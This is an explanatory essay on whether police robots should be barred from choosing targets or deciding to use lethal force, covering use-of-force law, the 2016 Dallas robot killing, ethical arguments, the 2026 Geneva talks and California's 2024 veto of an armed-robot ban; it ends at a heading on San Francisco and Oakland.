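# Why police robots are barred from choosing targets and deciding to use lethal force

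## Police robots and the decisions involved in lethal force

A police robot is a ground machine or drone that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result. Police use these robots to handle bombs, answer emergency calls and patrol public places. Very few carry weapons, but some laws, policies and proposals would bar them from choosing whom the police may kill or deciding when to use lethal force. Other proposals would ban weapons on police robots altogether. Some people accept armed robots as long as a human operates them, and some would let a machine decide once it proved reliable enough. All of these positions depend on which tasks the machine performs, and which people still perform, when police use it to apply force.

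### What police robots do now

The definition above follows the legal scholar Ryan Calo, and Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari use it in their survey of the field, *Regulating Police Robots*. It is deliberately broad, covering both drones that a pilot steers by hand and machines that patrol alone. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars think no good legal definition of a robot exists.

The most familiar police robots are bomb disposal machines, which approach a suspect package on wheels or treads while officers stay back. Police use of drones is growing fast. Since 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, have flown drones from the roof of their headquarters to emergency calls, and by 2023 they had done so more than 16,000 times. By the department's own figures, a drone reaches the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for a ground unit, and the drone operator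 closes nearly a quarter of cases without sending anyone. In one case, a caller reported a man waving a gun. The operator saw through the drone's camera that it was a lighter and told the officers on their way that the man was unarmed.

Police also use robots for patrol. In 2023 the New York City police announced that a Knightscope K5, a robot with thermal cameras, would patrol Times Square and its subway station. Some Chinese patrol robots compare the faces of passers-by with a database of suspects. In *Make Room for Robots*, Moe and Andrews (2026) describe a police robot in a subway station and a drone over a busy intersection, and stress how much robots differ in function, size and autonomy.

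Armed police robots remain the exception. Isaacs and colleagues mention that police outside the United States have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. These less-lethal weapons are meant to incapacitate, but they can still kill. The only deliberate killing in the survey is the one in Dallas in 2016.

### How much a robot does by itself

Autonomy is the extent to which a robot can pursue a goal without human intervention. Isaacs and colleagues treat it as a spectrum and describe four arrangements along it, with examples of robots moving about and handling objects. The last column below hypothetically extends each arrangement to a gun.

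| Arrangement | What the operator does | What the robot does | If the robot carried a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Commands each action | Carries out the command | The operator aims and fires |
| Assisted remote control | Steers and gives commands | Avoids a collision, or helps to grip an object | The operator chooses the person and fires; the robot steadies the aim |
| Supervisory control | Sets a destination, watches and can override | Makes its own way there | The robot chooses a person and fires unless the operator stops it |
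| Executive control | Sets a general goal | Works out and performs the steps, such as an unsupervised patrol | The operator orders it to end an attack; the robot does the rest |

A single robot can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) describes the Chinese AnBot, which patrols independently but grabs a person with its mechanical arm, or uses its electric riot-control device, only when a remote operator gives the command. Whether AnBot counts as "an autonomous robot" therefore depends on the task, since it is autonomous in moving but remote-controlled in using force.

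A robot that steers itself around a parked car is much less worrying than one that chooses whom to approach, and rules can reflect that difference. The Policing Project's *Police Robot Accountability* proposes that human operators decide where a police robot patrols and how it interacts with people, and that the system automatically log their commands.

### The steps of a lethal act

A police shooting can be over in a second or two, and it is easy to think of it as one decision. It contains several. Suppose that police send an armed drone into a shopping centre after reports of gunfire:

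1. **Detection.** Something in the camera picture is a person.
2. **Target identification.** This particular person is someone against whom the police may use lethal force. He is the attacker, and not a security guard or a customer who has picked up the attacker's gun.
3. **Threat judgement.** He is about to shoot, as opposed to surrendering, running away or reloading.
4. **Force decision.** The police must use force on him now, because a warning, a delay or a less-lethal weapon would not do.
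5. **Firing.** Somebody or something releases the shot.

In practice, these steps don't always happen in a strict order. Identifying a target usually depends on some judgment of the threat, and an officer may revise both while raising a weapon. The steps can still be divided between software and an officer. Software might detect people in the image and leave everything else to the officer. Or it might also mark one of them as the gunman, rate the danger and recommend a shot, so that the officer only has to press a button. A human fires in both cases, so a rule based only on who pulls the trigger would treat them the same.

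The prohibition therefore concerns the judgements behind the use of force more than the act of firing. *Lethal authority* means the deciding say, in law or in practice, over target identification or the decision to use force. A commander who orders a shot has lethal authority without touching a weapon. One party can also hold this authority in law while another holds it in practice. In the Chula Vista call, the officers on the ground had the legal power to use force, but the drone operator's report shaped what they expected to meet. That operator was a person, who looked and judged correctly. If a program had supplied the label "gun" and the officers had acted on it without looking for themselves, the program would have held some of the lethal authority, although no law had given it any.

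### When the law lets police kill

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures, is the main constitutional limit on police force in the United States. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that killing a suspect to stop his escape is a seizure and therefore has to be reasonable.

The case began in Memphis in 1974. Officer Elton Hymon answered a call about a prowler, went behind the house and saw 15-year-old Edward Garner crouching at a chain-link fence. Using a flashlight, Hymon could see the boy's face and hands and was "reasonably sure" that he had no weapon. Hymon called to him to halt. Garner started to climb, and Hymon shot him in the back of the head. The boy had taken ten dollars and a purse. Hymon had acted under a Tennessee statute that allowed officers to use "all the necessary means" to make an arrest.

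The Court held the statute unconstitutional as applied to unarmed suspects who pose no danger. Police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if it is necessary to prevent the escape and the officer has probable cause (reasonable factual grounds) to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. The officer must also give a warning when feasible. Hymon had no grounds to think Garner was dangerous, so the shooting did not meet this standard.

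Garner's death also shows the difference between necessary and proportionate force, which people often confuse. Force is *necessary* when nothing milder would achieve the aim. Hymon's shot may well have been necessary to stop the escape, because he was wearing heavy boots and carrying equipment, and the Court assumed that a later arrest was unlikely. Force is *proportionate* when the harm it does is not out of scale with the harm it prevents. The shot was plainly disproportionate. The Court pointed out that Garner faced a fine of at most $50 under local law for running away.

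One part of the opinion is especially relevant to robots. The old common-law rule let officers use whatever force they needed to stop a fleeing felon. It developed when police almost always had to be close to someone to kill them, which put the officers at some risk. Handguns later let police kill from a distance, and this was one of the Court's reasons for no longer applying the rule literally.

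*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test for force during a stop or arrest. FLETC's *Part I Graham v. Connor*, a text from the federal police training centres, recounts that Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He hurried in, saw a queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car, and Graham left the encounter with a broken foot. The Supreme Court ruled that judges must assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and must allow for split-second decisions. That viewpoint is awkward to apply when the officer sits at a screen, out of danger. Police Magazine quotes the three factors that the opinion lists: how severe the crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he is resisting or fleeing.

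FLETC's *Part II* illustrates the factors with the case of a man under an involuntary psychiatric commitment who had committed no crime. He sat on the ground holding on to a post while police and hospital staff surrounded him, and officers shocked him several times with an electronic control device. The force was excessive because, as *Part II* explains, a static stalemate did not create an immediate threat.

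In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far back a court should look when judging whether an officer's use of force was reasonable. Officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and fired twice into it without being able to see inside. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, in which Felix could reasonably have feared for his life, and ruled in his favour. All nine justices rejected that method. They held that courts must weigh the totality of the circumstances, with no time limit, because earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or harmless. In this case, a court must also consider that the stop was about tolls and how the two men had dealt with each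 other before the car moved. The justices did not decide whether the shooting was reasonable or whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself.

Although *Barnes* applies to judges and does not prescribe how an officer should think, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person or a machine could judge a threat soundly from the last few frames of video.

Outside the United States, a common reference is Principle 9 of the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana in 1990. The Basic Principles are not a treaty. Principle 9 allows police to use firearms against people only when less extreme means are insufficient, and only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that involves a grave threat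 to life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger or prevent their escape. Intentional killing must also be strictly unavoidable in order to protect life.

Principle 9 is stricter than *Garner*. Suppose a man stabbed somebody in a fight an hour ago, has thrown away the knife and is now outrunning the police. Under the wording of *Garner*, his violent crime could be enough to justify a shot if nothing else would stop him and the officers had warned him where feasible. Under Principle 9, the officers could not shoot to kill unless his escape itself put someone's life at risk.

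*Imminent* means about to happen, with no time to wait. A man who raises a rifle towards a crowd is an imminent threat. A man who owns a rifle and has posted threats online may be very dangerous, but police have time to respond in another way. *Graham* uses the word "immediate" for much the same idea.

These terms all depend on predictions, which a camera cannot simply record. Calling a threat imminent means predicting what a person will do next. Calling force necessary means predicting that milder measures would fail, and judging proportionality means comparing the harm of the shot with a harm that has not yet happened.

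### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist with two rifles and a handgun, opened fire at the end of a downtown Dallas protest against police brutality. He killed five police officers and wounded nine other people, seven of them officers, according to the FBI summary in the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Dallas Police Shooting*. Investigators said recent police shootings of black men had angered him.

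Police cornered Johnson inside a building of El Centro College and negotiated with him. Command staff then agreed to use a remote-controlled robot, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*. KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting* reports that David Brown, the police chief, said soon afterwards that he had made the decision because negotiations had failed. The department sent in a bomb disposal robot with a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, and the blast killed Johnson. No US police force had killed anyone with a robot before. *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb*, a public records request that Silverman (2016) submitted four days after the blast, identified the machine as a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1.

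Officers controlled the robot remotely in every relevant respect. They had located Johnson and had been talking to him, so no machine had to identify him. Chief Brown's command staff discussed the plan, and he kept authority over lethal force throughout and decided to use it. Officers then used the robot to bring the explosive close to Johnson without going in themselves.

The known review of the killing was criminal. All police shootings in Dallas go before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. Investigators presented their findings more than a year after the attack, and on 31 January 2018 the district attorney's office announced that the grand jury had declined to charge the officers. This is weaker than a ruling that the killing was lawful, because a grand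 jury does not decide whether force was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the point either. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) notes that the authorities had withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations. The transcripts bear on whether Johnson posed an immediate threat, which is the only factor in real doubt, since his crime was extremely severe and he had not surrendered. He was cornered, and police can sometimes wait out a siege. If he was ready to shoot anyone who came within range, and the officers could not keep people out of it, the killing passes each of the tests above. If they could have waited safely, his death is hard to call strictly unavoidable, and even the "immediate threat" of *Graham* is open to argument. In the same year as Johnson's death, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's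 Department used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded hostage-taker, but that man's situation was different, so the case does not prove that Dallas police had the same option.

Lethal robots did not become routine after Dallas, though San Francisco approved and then revoked a policy allowing them in 2022. The survey by Isaacs and colleagues, whose references run to the summer of 2023, records no police robot that killed on its own decision. This is some evidence that it had not happened by then, but the survey covers products and regulation rather than tracking deaths, and it does not cover the three years since. Isaacs and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons as something armies are developing and domestic police might one day adopt. They want lawmakers to prohibit police from using them before any department tries.

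## The case that a machine may never decide to kill

Some opponents of autonomous police weapons hold that a machine may never decide to kill a person, however well it performs. Philosophers call such a rule categorical because it does not depend on results. Someone who supports a ban only because the technology is unproven could drop the objection once the technology worked.

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once switched on, finds, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most writing on the subject concerns war. Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, was one of the few authors to look closely at the police. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2014) reviewed 146 countries' laws on the use of force by police and urged the UN Human Rights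 Council to stay engaged with autonomous weapons. He later concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement. He did not object to autonomy in machines that a person really controls, because he thought they could help that person act well, though the person should then be held to a higher standard.

In *Defending the Boundary*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy law institute, Brehm (2017) similarly concludes that outside the fighting of a war, a human must be personally and continuously engaged in every use of force. Asaro (2016), in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, imagines a robot police officer to argue against any proposal to let automated systems use violent force on people. In *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021), Human Rights Watch calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in all circumstances, including law enforcement and border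 control. It argues that letting machines select and attack people without meaningful human control "crosses a moral line".

Writers who make this case mix claims about what machines cannot do with claims about what machines should not do. Engineers may one day answer the objection that a robot cannot recognise surrender, but they cannot answer the objection that a robot should not decide to kill even when its decision would be correct. A fair way to test each argument is to imagine a police robot that judges threats as well as a good officer does, and ask how much of the argument still applies.

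### Nobody is a target by status

In war, soldiers may attack an enemy soldier because he belongs to the enemy's forces, even if he is asleep or otherwise threatening no one. They must spare him if he is wounded or surrendering. Brehm calls this categorical targeting and accepts that it leaves some room for lawful autonomous weapons. A machine may be able to recognise a category such as "enemy tank".

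Police have no enemy in that sense, and the first argument starts from there:

- Police owe protection to everyone, including the person they may have to shoot.
- Someone to whom they owe protection can become a lawful target only through what he is doing, never through who he is.
- Police therefore may not use a weapon that selects people by category.

Heyns supports the first premise. He counts protecting life among a state's central duties and considers unlawful killing by the state's own agents a particularly serious breach. He calls police officers "citizens in uniform" who act on behalf of other citizens. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) mentions an example of the kind of weapon the argument rules out, a swarm of drones programmed to kill everyone in a red sweater, everyone who carries a poster, or everyone who speaks a certain language.

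The argument is sound but limited, because a designer could get around it with a robot that fires only at someone who is shooting into a crowd. That robot would choose its target for what he is doing. To exclude it too, the argument must rely more on its first premise. The police should still try to keep the gunman alive, which may mean talking to him, waiting, or using a less-lethal weapon. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a report by Human Rights Watch, doubts that a machine could communicate well enough to defuse such a situation. But software can now hold a fluent conversation, so it is risky to assume that machines will always lack this ability.

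The duty of protection also covers the people the gunman is shooting at. If a robot could stop him sooner than an officer could, that duty would count partly in favour of using the robot. So the argument gives good reason to forbid a police robot that hunts people on a list, but it does not show that a robot may never decide to kill.

### This person, at this moment

The second argument starts from the tests for deadly force, which police have to meet afresh for every person they shoot. Brehm calls this the duty to individuate force, and the argument built on it has three premises:

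1. Police may kill only if it is necessary and proportionate to kill this person now.
2. A program sorts people into categories that its designers fixed in advance.
3. No categories fixed in advance can cover everything that might matter in a particular case.
4. So the output of a program cannot show that killing this person now is justified.

Brehm examines weapons that guard a perimeter, such as the edge of a military camp. Suppose police put one around a power station after a bomb threat. It warns anybody who crosses the line and shoots if they keep walking. A bomber would fit the category "crossed the line and ignored a warning", but so would a deaf man, a drunk on his way home and a confused patient from a nearby hospital. An officer at the fence might see within a few seconds that something is odd about one of these people and hold fire, even if he couldn't name the rule he was following.

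Engineers can already build a system that aims and fires a gun with some accuracy, Asaro explains, but it is hard to program one to determine when force is necessary. That depends on what people in a society expect of one another: whether someone is able to do harm, and whether he intends to. Asaro adds that police have to recognise people who need special consideration, such as children, the deaf, the mentally ill and people in the middle of a medical emergency. Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor as the UN's expert, saw a similar difficulty for soldiers. As Brehm quotes him, they have to tell lawful targets from other people in a context "not readily susceptible of categorization".

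One objection is that officers use categories too. They are trained to see a hand moving to the waistband as a possible reach for a gun, and some shoot people who were reaching for a phone. The law of deadly force is itself a set of general rules written in advance. The argument still holds because a person, unlike a program, can notice that a fact nobody foresaw has become important and set the category aside. The *Barnes* ruling depends on this ability, since it requires courts to weigh everything that led up to a shot without listing beforehand what may count.

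A second objection has grown stronger since this argument was published. The premise about fixed categories fits a tripwire very well but a modern learned model less well, because such a model responds to a great deal of detail in a scene and nobody wrote its rules one by one. Its training still determines in advance how it will respond, and somebody still has to choose the threshold at which it acts. But people can investigate whether a model can cope with unforeseen situations, and the answer may change.

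Some opponents of autonomous weapons concede this. In his Leiden doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) accepts that such weapons may come to meet the requirements of human rights law as technology advances. Anyone who agrees with him can still use the argument about individual judgement against the machines that police could buy today, but it then supports a ban only for as long as machines fall short of those requirements, not a permanent one.

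### A killing that nobody considered

Under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, no one shall be "arbitrarily deprived of his life". The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the treaty, interprets "arbitrarily" to cover killings that are unjust, unpredictable, unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate, as well as those that are illegal.

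Opponents of autonomous weapons use the word "arbitrary" in two ways. Human Rights Watch applies it to results, arguing that machines would fail the tests of necessity, proportionality and last resort because they could not read subtle cues in behaviour or weigh one harm against another. Their use of force would therefore be "arbitrary and unlawful". This repeats the argument about individual judgement and has the same limits.

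The other version is about procedure. It holds that a killing is arbitrary if nobody considered whether this person should die. Nobody does so when a machine decides, so the killing is arbitrary even if an officer in the same place would have been right to fire. Brehm opens her briefing with a similar remark by the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who says that if the lethal decision is purely automatic, the only human whom anyone can directly identify as the cause of death is the victim, who walked into the weapon's path.

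An obvious reply is that many police officers do not deliberate either. A frightened officer may fire within a second of seeing a dark object, and a prejudiced one may see a threat in a black teenager that he would not see in a white one. Heyns cites an estimate that police killed 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, about one in every 25 violent deaths, and adds that some of these killings were lawful and others were not. A machine that applies the same threshold to everybody might be less arbitrary, in the everyday sense of the word, than some of the officers who caused those deaths.

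Asaro has two answers. The first is that existing police practice would be, he writes, a terrifyingly low bar for a machine. If an officer kills arbitrarily out of panic, that is a reason to train or dismiss the officer, not to accept killing by a machine. The second is that replacing the officer does not remove prejudice. Engineers have built automatic taps that fail to detect dark-skinned hands, and film manufacturers once tuned their stock to suit white faces. A robot could likewise be consistent and still be wrong about every deaf man it meets. Even a robot with no such flaw could do harm depending on where the police send it. If they choose its routes from past records, it will patrol poor and minority districts more heavily, make more stops there and produce more records that seem to justify its presence.

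These answers address the claim that a machine would be fairer, but they don't show that a human decision keeps a killing from being arbitrary. An officer who shoots out of prejudice has not given his victim the consideration that the argument is based on. Opponents can therefore claim at most that human deliberation is necessary but not sufficient.

Engineers chose what the robot would treat as a threat, lawyers may have checked their choices, and a police chief approved the robot's use. One could argue that these people deliberated in advance and that the robot merely carries out their judgement.

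American courts have dealt with a much simpler version of this problem. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a couple in Iowa had rigged a shotgun to the bedroom door of an empty farmhouse, and it badly injured a trespasser who had come to take old bottles and jars. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his award of damages. The couple had planned the shot, but they had planned it for anyone who opened the door. The court's reasoning does not settle the matter in favour of a categorical ban, however, because it relied on the principle that an owner may not do with a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person. On that principle, the couple were at fault for shooting a man they could not lawfully have shot themselves, and a device that fired only when its owner could lawfully have fired would be allowed.

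Brehm's requirement is stricter, since she wants a person engaged at the time of every use of force. There is a good reason to prefer it for police. A programmer works months ahead and knows nothing about the person the robot will confront, so she approves only a policy for dealing with a type of person. But a person can also make the judgement much closer to the use of force. Suppose a commander watches a gunman on a roof through a drone's camera and tells the drone to fire if he raises the rifle again within the next ten seconds. The machine judges the final movement and fires, but it is hard to say that nobody deliberated about him, because the commander considered him on facts that were nearly current. Advance judgement can therefore count as deliberation when, unlike the programmer's, it concerns a particular person and the facts have had little time to change.

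If a robot judged as well as a good officer and examined the man's behaviour just as carefully, opponents could no longer object that nobody had considered him, only that no *human being* had. They would need a further reason why that matters, and they usually appeal to human dignity.

### Dignity

The dignity argument starts from the premise that every person has a worth that makes it wrong to treat them as a mere object. Anyone who decides to kill a person can respect that worth only by understanding what a human life is and taking its loss seriously. A machine does neither, so when it decides to kill someone, the killing violates the victim's dignity, even if the police were entitled to shoot.

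At the UN, Heyns warned that taking human deliberation out of life-and-death decisions could be incompatible with dignity and the principle of humanity, Brehm reports. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a similar point in November 2026 when he said that machines cannot understand the value of human life, according to Blick's *Volker Türk*, a Swiss news report. Saxon bases the argument from dignity on law. The Covenant's preamble derives human rights from the inherent dignity of the person, so in his view dignity must guide the reading of every right in it. He accepts that machines might one day satisfy the rules on force, but argues that letting them make decisions that involve complex and conflicting values would still violate dignity.

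The victim dies whether a person or a machine decides to shoot, and if the shot comes without warning, he never learns which it was. The argument from dignity would fail in such a case if dignity depended on what the victim experiences, so its defenders have to say that a person can be wronged without feeling it. Ordinary moral thinking allows for this. If a judge convicted a guilty man by tossing a coin, the man would have a serious complaint, even though the verdict was correct and even if he never heard about the coin.

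The victim, too, would often know that a machine was deciding. A man who faces an officer can plead, explain himself or put down the knife, and the officer can relent. Engineers might build a robot that recognises surrender and waits for it. This would remove much of the practical difference, but the man would still have nobody to appeal to. Some people will find that decisive, while others will think he would gladly give up the appeal for a lower chance of being shot by mistake.

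The prejudiced officer is also a problem for this argument, because he does not respect his victim's dignity either. A defender can answer that the officer is at least capable of respect, so the law can require it of him and condemn him for withholding it, whereas it makes no sense to demand respect from a device. This is a reasonable answer, but it shifts attention from the victim to the killer. It explains what is wrong with letting a machine decide without showing that the machine's victim is worse off than the bigot's.

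Anyone who accepts the argument must also accept that some people may die whom a robot could have saved. Suppose that a robot could stop a gunman ten seconds before any officer could, and that in those ten seconds he kills two people, whose dignity also matters. Defenders can reply that a state bears more responsibility for the people it kills than for deaths it fails to prevent, but philosophers are divided on views of this kind. Saxon himself takes a less absolute position. He objects to the *regular* use of autonomous weapons in police situations that call for complex value judgements, and he favours designs in which people and machines work together.

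Of the four grounds for a ban, only dignity would still support one if machines became accurate, so the view that a machine may never decide to kill depends on it. Dignity is also the hardest ground to prove to someone who doubts it. A critic who thinks only the number of innocent deaths matters can accept every fact in the argument and still not be persuaded.

### What UN bodies say about policing

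In General Comment 36 (2018), its interpretation of the right to life, the Human Rights Committee says that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult legal and ethical questions. Such comments carry weight in legal argument but do not bind states. The Committee says that states should not develop or operate these weapons, in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life and other international law. Because the rule applies in peacetime, it covers police robots, but a government could satisfy it by proving that its robots comply.

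Heyns and the UN's expert on freedom of assembly had taken a firmer position in a 2016 joint report on how police should manage assemblies. Brehm recounts that they called for a ban on autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control.

Türk went further in his statement of November 2026. Anews' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026) quotes him as saying that a machine "must never have the power to decide whether a human being survives or ...". He opposed both lethal and less-lethal autonomous weapons in policing, so his rule would also cover a robot that decides for itself to use a Taser. According to Blick, he reasoned that machines cannot continuously assess, in context, whether force is necessary and whether something less harmful would do, so their use of force would always be unlawful. He also saw dangers for peaceful assembly and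 equal treatment.

The claim that machines cannot assess necessity does not by itself justify Türk's rule "without exception", because it would not rule out a machine that could. He has to rely on his other premise, that a machine does not understand what a life is worth.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

None of these statements is a treaty, though governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement used to restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's five-yearly review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, would open negotiations.

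AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains that the convention works by consensus, so any one country can stop an agreement. Russia, Israel and the United States had signalled that they would oppose binding rules, and Washington proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines instead, as WGCU reported when the talks opened. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, their text referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

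A group of government experts now has two years to develop this instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations a month earlier.

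Even a complete success in Geneva would have changed little directly for police robots. The convention belongs to the law of armed conflict, and Brehm notes that discussions under it deal with weapons only as means of warfare. A ban in war does not automatically apply to the police. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on rioters. A government could in principle agree in Geneva to a strict rule for its army and still let its police buy the same machine.

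The talks could still affect police indirectly. Human rights groups warn that the more armies adopt these weapons, the more likely they are to spread to police in repressive states, WGCU reports. A military ban would slow that spread by shrinking the market. Frustrated governments could also write their own treaty outside the convention, as they did with landmines in the 1990s. The landmine treaty forbids its members to use anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, so it applies to police as well as soldiers. An autonomous weapons treaty with the same wording would give Human Rights Watch the ban it wants, at least in the countries that joined.

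Until then, a police department that wants to let a robot choose its targets is subject to general human rights law and whatever its own legislature has enacted. Heyns wrote that national laws are the first line of defence for the right to life and in many cases effectively the last, and he warned that it is too late to attend to them once tensions have arisen.

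## Whether to ban all armed police robots or only those that decide for themselves

People who believe that a machine should never decide to kill may still want the police to have armed robots, as long as an officer decides when to fire. They can support a *narrow ban*, which forbids robots that choose targets or decide to use force but leaves remote-controlled weapons to the ordinary law on police force. A *wide ban* forbids police from arming any robot, whoever controls it. Supporters of the wide ban doubt that the narrow one would last long, and they consider remote-controlled weapons dangerous in themselves.

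### The case against any weapon

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has campaigned since 2021 to ban all weapons on police drones and ground robots. It would not make an exception even for a case like Dallas.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took longer to reach this view. In 2016, a few months after Dallas, it opposed armed drones but accepted that police might sometimes be right to kill with a remote-controlled ground robot, if the threat to life was imminent and they had no other reasonable option. Six years later, *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots* (Stanley, 2022) set out the ACLU's much stricter position that police should not use robots to kill, subdue, push or even nudge anyone, though they could keep their bomb disposal machines.

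Stanley concedes that anyone can invent a story in which an armed robot saves the day. But he objects that such cases are a tiny share of those in which police use force, and that officers who use it wrongly rarely face consequences. He writes that since 2013, more than 98 per cent of police shootings have led to no criminal charge against the officer.

His main worry is that people use force more readily when they run no risk themselves. An officer who would have to walk into a building to confront someone has a strong personal reason to wait or keep talking that an operator at a screen lacks. The Policing Project describes a related fear that police will find it easier to hurt a figure on a screen than a person in front of them. The ACLU pointed out in 2016 that an operator may also know less, because he cannot look around or listen as an officer on the scene can, and a poor signal may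 limit him further. EFF adds that an officer on the scene is more likely to notice a chance to calm things down.

The ACLU expected overuse to be worse with less-lethal weapons, because police see less at stake in using a Taser or tear gas and may use them in riots, where it is hard to aim at the right person. The EFF fears that people would stay away from protests if they expected armed robots there.

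This reasoning is plausible, but Stanley goes too far when he calls overuse "inevitable", since he offers no measurements of how remote operators behave. The Policing Project more carefully treats the effect of armed robots on people as a question for research.

EFF also argues that police tools acquired for emergencies spread to ordinary work, which campaigners call mission creep. Its example is the cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast to locate phones. Police acquired it in the name of fighting terrorism and later used it to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, an excerpt from a press interview, Asaro gives the example of SWAT teams, heavily armed units that police created to deal with bank robberies and armed riots. Police now use them overwhelmingly to serve drug warrants, as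 many as 60,000 times a year across the country.

SWAT teams are a better comparison for armed robots than surveillance devices are, because surveillance devices can spread unnoticed and armed raids cannot. Still, the Policing Project knew of no second case like Dallas, although few laws stopped American police from repeating it. This may be partly because Dallas officers had to improvise a weapon from a bomb disposal machine. A purpose-built armed robot would be easier to use, and the ACLU reported in 2016 that vendors were already citing Dallas to sell robots designed to kill.

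The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on armed police robots instead of a permanent ban. Its framework, *Police Robots*, covers both ground robots and drones, and the moratorium would apply to lethal and less-lethal force. The group argues that armed robots are an unacceptable risk at present because police oversight is too weak and the law protects officers too well from liability. A task force could study the products on the market, consult the communities most likely to encounter them, and work out what safeguards are needed. It might also recommend ending legal immunity for reckless or negligent injuries caused with robots.

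The moratorium would forbid police from putting weapons on robots, threatening anyone with a robot, or using any attachment in a way reasonably likely to injure someone. The last prohibition is useful because a rule against "armed robots" might not cover a drone that police fly into somebody's face. Someone who favours a narrow ban could accept the moratorium for a few years and argue about the conditions for ending it.

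### The case for a human operator at a distance

Officers often have almost no time to judge a threat, as in the *Barnes* case, and fear may make them shoot too soon. A robot's operator in another building is in no danger from the suspect, so he can wait while the suspect shouts, waves a knife or refuses to come out, and can ask a commander for advice. The Policing Project summarises supporters' argument that this distance might let police end an incident with pepper spray or a Taser when officers at close range would have used their guns.

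Distance also changes how an officer can justify using lethal force. Asaro observes that police who kill almost always say they were defending themselves, but a robot has no right to self-defence. He uses this to argue against lethal robots, but it could equally support a strict rule for remote-controlled ones, under which an operator may fire only to protect other people, not the robot.

How much extra time the operator has depends on the situation. If a man has barricaded himself in a house and the police have cleared the street, they can wait for hours, so it is hard to call killing him strictly unavoidable. If a man is shooting people in a shopping centre, lethal force may well be necessary, but the operator has no more time than an officer would, because any delay may let him kill someone else. The argument from distance therefore supports using less-lethal robots at a siege more strongly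 than it supports using lethal robots in any situation.

California's governor used the example of a siege when he vetoed a broad ban in 2024. The bill, AB 2681, would have made it an offence, with a fine of $100 to $2,000, to build, modify, sell or operate a robot with a mounted weapon, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024). The robot manufacturer Boston Dynamics sponsored it. In June, the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024), an analysis for legislators, recorded no known opposition and a vote of 71 to 0 in the Assembly. Audacy's *Gov. Newsom vetoes killer drone ban bill* reports that police groups objected only at the last minute, because the bill had no exception for them.

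Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 22 September. In *AB 2681 Veto Message*, he supported its aim but objected that it would also stop "beneficial law enforcement use" of armed robots. He wrote that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to drive armed and barricaded suspects into the open with less-lethal force, or to protect officers from dangerous suspects. ACLU California Action (2024) replied that he had put the police lobby and the profits of weapons manufacturers above the safety of Californians.

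In his veto message, Newsom defends only less-lethal weapons under remote control. He does not argue for robots that carry rifles or robots that decide for themselves. Legislators could have met his objection by adding one exception, but a governor can only sign or veto such a bill as a whole, so his veto also blocked the parts he did not object to.

### San Francisco and Oakland

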